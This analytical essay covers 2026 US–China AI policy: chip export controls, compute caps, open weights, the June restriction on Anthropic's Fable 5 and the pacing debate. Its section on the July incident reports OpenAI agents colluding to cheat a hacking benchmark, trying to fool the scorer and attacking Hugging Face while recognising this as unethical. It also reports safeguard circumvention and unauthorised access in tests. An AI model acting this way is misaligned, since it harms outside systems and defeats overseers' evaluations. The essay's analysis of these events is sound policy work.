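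Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a narrower gap in chip quality. The best Western chips were about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but Nvidia's B200 is only about three times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 910C. McGuire, comparing newer Nvidia products, puts the gap at five times and expects it to reach 17 times by late 2027. But he thinks quantity is at least as serious a problem for China as quality.

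Forkast cites a very different forecast from Bernstein Research, which expects Chinese suppliers' share of their home market to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and their capacity to exceed demand in 2028. The market-share forecast is compatible with McGuire's, because Huawei could have half of a market that export controls had kept small. But McGuire expects the shortage to get worse as models need more compute, which contradicts the forecast of excess capacity.

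Chinese developers have had far more compute than Huawei's output suggests, though nobody has published a reliable total. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip components for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent chips.

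This helps explain why American companies can have more than ten times as much compute but lead by only months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months". It forecast that the lead will grow once Washington closes these routes, but that is less likely if Chinese companies have stayed close mainly by finding better methods.

The November rule begins to test this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu AI may have to delay its next large model, planned for November, until 2027. One of the sources attributed part of that delay to better defences against distillation, so the chip controls are not its only cause.

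Moonshot's forecast could mean that each new model would still be as close to the American frontier as before, but customers would use each one for longer, so their models would be about three months older on average. It could also mean that every step of research would take twice as long, in which case Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. The article doesn't establish which is more likely. It relies on anonymous sources and describes what companies expected a week after the rule took effect. Zhipu also released a smaller model that month and says the design lets it match models three or four times its size. Such adaptations could make the controls less effective.

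### Do export controls help or hurt a shared limit?

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe no matter who builds it also disagree about chips. Many of them were among the first to propose controlling compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea to AI safety researchers who, before 2022, saw hardware as a way to prevent misuse by anyone. It argues that American policymakers then used the idea against one country.

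Supporters of chip controls argue that an agreement to limit dangerous AI is easier to verify when fewer people own large clusters, since inspectors can watch 20 data centres more closely than 2,000. Through licensing, the government also learns where chips go, which the Diffusion Rule's drafters listed among its benefits. Anthropic adds that a wide American lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China, because a close race makes both governments reluctant to accept restrictions.

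Opponents of export controls argue that no limit can work without China, and that the controls give China reasons to refuse one. The 2025 Cairo Review essay argues that American policy has blocked progress towards international safety rules. It also warns that fear of an American breakthrough built on Taiwanese chips could lead China to act against Taiwan.

Some cooperation now seems possible despite the controls, since Trump and Xi discussed keeping AI under human control when they met in Shenzhen, on the day the rule on remote access took effect. But neither leader accepted a limit on development, and a government that is short of chips may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it that way. Controls could also make verification harder. As long as China relies on Nvidia and TSMC, a future agency could track most of the world's advanced chips from a few factories. If the controls push China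 to build a separate supply chain, inspectors would have to trust Chinese records of how many chips it makes. Someone who cares mainly about verification therefore has a reason to favor selling China some chips, with tracking, even though the sales would narrow the American lead.

### A cap that binds both sides

An export control limits only one country's compute. A mutual cap, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would apply the same limit to American and Chinese developers. The two governments would agree on the largest permitted training run, declare their big data centres and let inspectors check how many chips each centre has and how its owners use them.

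A cap on training at 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's order required a report, would leave inspectors a wide margin, since a cheat would need either a very large cluster or a very long time. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s for three months. A country that put its whole Diffusion Rule allocation of 50,000 chips in one place could do it in two months, so that rule would not have kept such models out of the middle group of countries. With 760 H100s, the threshold in the November rule, it would take more than ten years. Better algorithms would shrink the inspectors' margin over time.

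Agreeing on the level of a cap would be harder than checking compliance. Suppose the United States has 11 times as much compute as China. If the cap held both countries to China's total, American companies would have to switch off about 90% of their chips, which nobody who fears a Chinese lead would accept. A freeze at present levels would preserve the 11-to-1 ratio, so Beijing would have little reason to sign. A cap on single training runs would still bind the United States first, but it is a more plausible compromise because it leaves each country free to use the rest of its chips to run existing models.

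As part of the bargain, Washington could offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections. The January 2026 conditions on testing and remote users already resemble the terms of such a deal, though they bind only the Chinese side. China will have less reason to accept the offer once it can make enough chips of its own. People who only want the United States to win also disagree about whether export controls will speed up or delay that.

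### Adoption as the real contest

All these policies assume that training the best models matters most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends more on how well a country spreads a new technology through its economy. In his account of earlier industrial revolutions, the United States overtook Britain largely because many more of its firms and engineers learned to use new machinery, even where Europeans had invented it. According to Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Ding describes AI as a sprint to build an advanced system followed by a marathon of putting it to use.

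China's AI+ programme fits this view. The State Council's August 2025 plan aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China also has advantages that chip controls don't affect. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that its industrial base is more than twice as large.

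Chips still matter on Ding's view, because companies need them to run models as well as to train them. A country short of chips may be able to build a good model but have too little compute to run it for its factories and hospitals. Because adoption depends on running models, a supporter of withholding would have to restrict ordinary chips used for that purpose, such as the H20, as well as the best training chips. The American export programme also makes more sense on Ding's view, because it aims at everyday use of AI around the world.

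Jackson adds that adopting AI also does harm. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as the sociologist Charles Perrow thought accidents were in any complex, tightly connected system. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore argues that countries should compete on net benefit, the benefit left after subtracting the damage, and that resilience can be a competitive strength.

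Suppose one country adopts advanced AI first and gains 100 a year but loses 40 a year to accidents and disruption. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and, because it prepared, loses only 20. The first country is 120 ahead when the second starts, but the second nets 20 more each year and catches up after six years. If the second country lost 35 instead of 20, catching up would take 24 years, so resilience has to reduce losses considerably to make up for a late start.

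This gives a government that cares only about rank a reason to invest in safety. The argument works best in the intermediate futures Jackson has in mind, where AI brings large benefits and frequent, damaging accidents. If the first superintelligence gave its builder a decisive strategic advantage, or escaped everyone's control, there would be no long competition for a resilient country to win. Competing on resilience also gives a country little reason to help its rival avoid accidents, unless the damage would spread across borders. Jackson expects some of it would, through shared infrastructure, supply chains and information systems.

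## Open weights: spread them or hold them back

A government can loosen or tighten its rules on chips, but nobody can take back a model once its developer has published the weights. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that people who have downloaded a model can pass copies on, so deleting the original file achieves little. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single operator can shut down.

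Publication also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block the customers responsible. When people run an open model on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and they can alter it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Such changes take far less skill and computing power than training a model. Users also jailbreak closed models, meaning they find ways round the safeguards, but the company can then repair the safeguards for everyone.

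The same freedom makes open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a university can adapt one to a language that the model's developer neglected.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how freely publishing code and scientific ideas would affect the speed of progress, how close the competition would be, and who would hold power.

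Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up AI slightly. People alive today might gain from that, since almost 1% of the population dies each year and would miss any later benefits. But it would also leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI.

He was more concerned that publishing algorithms could bring the leading developers closer together, leaving none with enough of a lead to pause for safety work. This is most dangerous if some of that work, six months of it in his example, can begin only once the rest of the system is finished.

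Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. It also makes it less likely that any authority could coordinate the whole world, which Bostrom considered a drawback. If some future weapon were cheap to make and hard to defend against, someone would probably use it in a world with many independent holders of advanced AI. He doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

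Bostrom also thought openness could improve safety, because outside researchers might notice dangers that a developer preferred to overlook. He favoured sharing safety methods at any stage. Publishing other research seemed less risky early on, because a project could still stop publishing later, but a project that kept that option could not credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

His analysis was mainly about code and ideas, and he expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms. When a developer also publishes weights, rivals get a finished model without paying for the computing power used to train it, although they still need chips to run it and to build the next one.

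### The marginal-risk test

NTIA asked how much danger publication adds to what already exists. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

1. It is greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or less powerful models.
3. It comes from future open models and exceeds the risk from those already in circulation.

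The test guards against banning a model from which an attacker would learn nothing new. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended monitoring open models to prepare for possible action later. Closed models could give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do, because open models tended to match them within months or years. Companies and researchers sent NTIA estimates of this delay, including one of six months to a year and another of about a year and a half.

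NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of danger may come too late to prevent publication. Small increases in risk can also compound without any single release looking alarming. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5% over the last, together they raise it by 63%.

The third condition also gives the least careful developer a lot of influence, because each dangerous model it publishes makes the next one look less harmful by comparison. NTIA warned against using the test this way, writing that publishing another unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

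### Chinese open models and distillation

The US government soon moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that America should have the leading open models because they could become global standards in business and research. This is a relative-advantage argument for publishing weights. The plan left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly.

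A year later, the leading open models were Chinese. Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, recounts that Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2 briefly ranked first among open models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the world's largest open model. Ten days later, DeepSeek replaced older versions of its service with V4, which can take in about a million words or word fragments at once. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Kimi K3 had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

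American companies adopted Chinese open models because they were cheap and good enough. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. That ranking may overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, since customers who compare models on a marketplace are probably more sensitive to price than most. In May Anthropic wrote that businesses still used Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones.

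American officials and laboratories attribute much of China's progress to distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could sanction companies that did so. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its own complaint that month.

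Distillation weakens the case for keeping weights secret to protect a lead. Even if a company keeps its weights private, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. If the rival then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can use those abilities and remove the safeguards. People who fear a Chinese lead and people who fear terrorist misuse can both object to this.

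It is hard to say how much of China's progress depends on copying. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October, including limits on customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. If Chinese models fall further behind as such defences spread, that would suggest copying mattered a lot. But November's rule on rented chips could also slow Chinese developers, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

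### The restriction on Claude in June 2026

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also concerned who should have access to a dangerous ability, although both had closed weights. Anthropic built them on the same underlying model and released both on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards against hacking.

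Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic in effect made a marginal-risk argument by pointing out that all the other models it tested, including Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. It had already warned, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that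 applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others asked the same question. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether unrestricted models, including open ones, had the ability that concerned him (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose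 the controls.

#### Which framing did the restriction serve?

Lutnick's stated reason was mostly about relative advantage. He cited in his letter the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) also notes reports that Amazon's findings had made the White House worry about Chinese access. When the department lifted the controls, it cited a new assessment of the risk of diversion (Cyber Security News, 2026).

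But the order also covered citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these legal grounds unprecedented. Officials may have wanted to stop China from gaining access through other countries, or they may have feared misuse by anyone. The second motive would be a reason to restrict Americans too, since they can also attack a power grid. The order did not restrict them, but Lutnick was using an export law, which gave him little power over Americans at home.

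The conditions for lifting the controls fit the absolute-harm framing better, because a safeguard against hacking works against criminals of any nationality. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), which could describe either fear. The administration seems to have used a relative-advantage justification to guard against misuse, and there is little sign that loss of control played any part. Hostility toward Anthropic may also have contributed, since the administration had blacklisted the company earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models.

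The order also had drawbacks under both framings. It took a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. A foreign company that fears another shutdown now has a reason to choose an open model, and the best open models are Chinese.

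Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 only because Anthropic had kept its weights private, and he could not have recalled an open model such as Kimi K2.7. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open models. Yet Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the testing framework the White House showed companies in August left out American open-weight models, at least at first. The exemption makes sense as help for American developers competing with China, but it is hard to defend as protection against misuse. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

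### The July letter and the talk of a ban

After Kimi K3 appeared, people in Washington discussed banning Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reports that on 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea in his first post on X and shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed the letter by 2 August and thought the restriction on Fable 5 had given them good reason to worry. The signatories included Meta, Amazon, Google and, later, OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

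The signatories argued that America will win by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms, whether or not it has the best model. They said open weights would let a business choose a cheap model for routine work, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. They wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked for narrow legal remedies against companies that use it unlawfully.

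The signatories also argued that open weights improve safety. Outsiders can examine an open model and find faults that they might be unable to detect in a closed one, and defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

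Some signatories relied on Chinese open models, although the letter never mentions China and could be defending only American ones. The delivery company DoorDash ran some internal tasks on Kimi, and SpaceX owns the maker of Cursor, a coding tool with a model built on Kimi. Other signatories sell what open models need, such as Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. These products fit Bostrom's observation that a firm can profit from giving ideas away if it owns something that becomes more valuable as a result. These interests make the number of signatories less impressive.

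The US government did not ban Chinese models. By late November it had not punished any Chinese developer for distillation, and officials were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. Support for American open models was also uneven. In August, Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was not on the White House's list of 15 critical technologies.

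In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models, and that Beijing was using open weights to make other countries dependent. They called for a competitive American alternative. Their foreword compares Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent billions of dollars to remove.

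The comparison only partly fits. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba stops publishing, because China cannot recall open weights either. The company would depend on China mainly for the next version. That dependence could still matter, since the committees found that Chinese developers had begun trying to make money from their users, and Anthropic wrote in May that these developers seemed to be keeping their best models private. The committees also warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and running the model on its own servers would not protect the company from that.

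### Which facts would decide the question

The disagreement over open weights runs through both framings.

| | Reasons to publish | Reasons to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Win users and set standards before the rival does | Deny the rival a finished model to use and build on |
| Absolute harm | Let outsiders find dangers; keep power from a small group | Keep dangerous abilities from terrorists; preserve time for caution |

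People in the bottom row have disagreed about openness for at least a decade. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers were divided over it, and that many people feared a small group would build AGI and choose its values. A developer can let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights by giving vetted researchers access to them. This does much less to address fears of concentrated power, because the developer still decides who gets access.

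The case for withholding a model depends partly on how soon somebody else will publish an equally capable one. Even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose another open model with the same hacking ability will appear in six months, and defenders with private access to the withheld model need four months to fix the flaws it can find. Publishing immediately would leave those flaws open to attack for four months, while waiting would give defenders time to fix them first. If repairs take two years, the same delay shortens the exposure from 24 months to 18. Software companies can often fix a flaw quickly, but there may be no quick defence against a new pathogen. Someone worried about misuse could therefore accept open models that are good at programming while opposing any that would help make biological weapons.

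If the goal is relative advantage, the decision to publish a model's weights depends mostly on what the rival would learn and whether users would stay. Publishing a model no better than Kimi K3 would teach Chinese developers little and might win back customers, but publishing one a year ahead would give away much of the American lead. If companies can switch between open models in an afternoon, winning users brings little lasting influence, and the fear of dependence on China is exaggerated.

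The largest open models need data centres to run, so publishing their weights gives power mostly to companies and governments that already have the chips. This weakens the argument that openness spreads power widely. The need for data centres also makes misuse easier to police, because an attacker may have to rent computing power from a company that can refuse. Both effects fade as smaller models become more capable.

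An American ban on publishing frontier models would leave the Chinese ones in circulation. It could still keep a more dangerous American model out of terrorists' hands, but only until a Chinese developer published one as capable. Lasting protection would need China's agreement, which may be easier to get if Chinese companies are already keeping their best models private for commercial reasons.

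## Racing or slowing: the dispute of 2023 to 2026

Limits on chips and weights affect who can build and use advanced AI, but they leave American companies free to develop it as fast as they can. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped.

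No pause followed, partly because nobody could enforce one. The signatories of the open letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, and a company that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Opponents also argued that China would not stop. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", as Transformer recounts. The argument was stronger against an indefinite ban than against a six-month halt, which would have shortened American companies' lead by at most six months. But the signatories had asked for "at least" six months, so opponents had some reason to doubt that the pause would end after six.

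Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He writes that studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but it applies less well to institutions. Governments could have spent those years working out how to inspect data centres and train evaluators, both of which Amodei now wants done quickly.

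### What changed in 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI is playing a growing part in building its successors, which he fears could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar view by early September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his judgement that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

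Amodei's second reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

#### How the attack happened

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, later reconstructed what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents discovered one another through a shared store of software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up.

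The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, many of them aimed at fooling the scorer. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

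The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of earlier tests that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Activity declined within about a day, after many of the agents' runs had ended and the rest had found little of use.

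Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. Its security team first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell defenders from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own hardware. The episode also supports the argument that defenders need open models.

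#### What the incident is evidence of

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 of computing credits from the company. OpenAI could redact confidential information from their findings. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents or the company's plans to prevent another one.

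Within those limits, the incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of its own agents with no enemy involved. A Chinese defeat in the AI race would not have prevented it. The incident also weakens the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, since nearly all the agents that encountered the attack joined it. Similar but less serious incidents happened elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed in September that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases during security tests.

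The incident is much weaker evidence of a danger to everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power or hurt people, and the investigators judged them significantly less reliable than human researchers. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks that within six to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly aligned, might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Both forecasts depend on abilities growing faster than developers can correct this kind of behaviour, which is plausible but can't be established from one incident.

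The attack also revealed a gap in the usual approach to regulation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A law that required safety tests only before release would not have covered the prototype.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, among them Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but unlike the signatories of 2023, they did not ask anyone to stop (Nolan, 2026).

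Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought critics had misread the letter as a demand for slow progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. On this reading, even a paced industry would move very fast by historical standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit it to immediate action, although it had already stopped training the model behind the attack. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". He argued that a few institutions should not keep superintelligence to themselves.

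Anthropic paused some of its own training around the start of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
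2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not happen in that order. As Bauschard describes it, Amodei also argued that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the CCP. He feared that if China took the lead, it would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, should it escape them, could dominate democracies militarily. The essay thus starts from the absolute-harm framing but limits caution according to relative advantage.

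### How others responded

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Such agreement is easy to give, but Altman's promise about evaluators was at least specific enough for outsiders to check.

Trump rejected the idea. Superville and Tang reported that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". A day later he called the concern a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already argued that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Trump objects that the danger is imaginary, so a worse accident might change his mind, but only evidence of Chinese restraint would answer Bessent's objection,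 which could hold even if the danger were real.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Congress was divided and thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. Two weeks later, Trump joined six companies in the voluntary White House accord, but it set no limit on the speed of AI development.

Pachocki made a better case for speed than either of them. He argued that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents as they act, so slowing down could leave them less protected. This is an absolute-harm argument for moving fast, but Pachocki warned against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

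#### Beijing's objections

Amodei had also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

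The state newspaper Global Times used the absolute-harm framing against the American position. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) argued that declaring a winner would not make shared risks disappear. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the newspaper that governance should not be used to lock in an existing technological lead. Both points are reasonable, but neither Chen nor Xin proposed that Chinese companies slow down. Another analyst in the same article said that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

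#### Who should set the pace?

Some American critics accepted that AI was moving too fast but did not want Amodei to decide what to do about it. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers working alongside them will probably apply for a job at the same company.

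The Hugging Face investigation is a partial answer, since outside researchers published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI had invited them in, decided what they could examine, and could have refused them access. A legal right of access would remove much of this weakness, and Amodei asked governments to require other companies to allow such access.

### The November sequel

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five principles:

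- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- they must test the models and submit to audits;
- they must admit embedded evaluators;
- they must obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- they must pace the frontier.

He wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

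By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that it had also taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic is free to drop them, and they do not bind its competitors.

Amodei hopes that competitors will copy good practices anyway, because researchers and customers prefer careful companies. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that such a company's success also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the harm from this speedup outweighs the benefit. He believes that even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, and if so, the company is pulling others towards superintelligence in return for safeguards that will not be enough. Amodei thinks that good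 choices can make the risks very small, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is.

### Can a country slow down and keep its lead?

Amodei's central claim is that companies can gain a year or two for safety research without sacrificing America's lead. Whether they can depends on what determines China's speed. Suppose again that the leader, here the United States, is six months ahead and halves its speed:

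| How China advances | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Independently, at the old American pace | It disappears after 12 months |
| Only by copying American models, six months late | It stays at six months, though the gap in capability halves |
| Independently, at 40% of the old American pace | It slowly grows |

Bessent's objection assumes something like the first row. The AI Futures Project and Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who now campaigns for AI regulation, argue for the second. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) writes that Chinese companies would probably slow down if American companies did, because they own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and have relied heavily on distillation. Similarly, mtslive suggests in *America First* that the United States could control the pace of AI development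 alone because no other country can produce a frontier model.

Amodei's proposals are closer to the third row. He wants to reduce how fast China can advance without American help by withholding chips and stopping distillation. These measures would also weaken Hyams's argument, because China would have less reason to slow down with the United States if it no longer copied American models. The United States could still slow down safely, but only if China's independent speed were lower than the reduced American speed. Nobody has a good measurement of China's independent speed, and it could jump if a Chinese laboratory automated its research while American law forbade American laboratories from doing the same.

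#### The conditions

The plan therefore depends on American and allied companies slowing down together, because otherwise the careful ones will lose customers and researchers to the rest. Competitors who agree to limit their progress may break competition law, so they need the government's help, which Trump has shown little interest in giving.

Export controls have to work too. In his sequel, Amodei asks Congress for three bills to tighten them. Mowshowitz summarises the sequel's answer to fears about China as a claim that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is more convincing for a delay of a few months than for one of two years.

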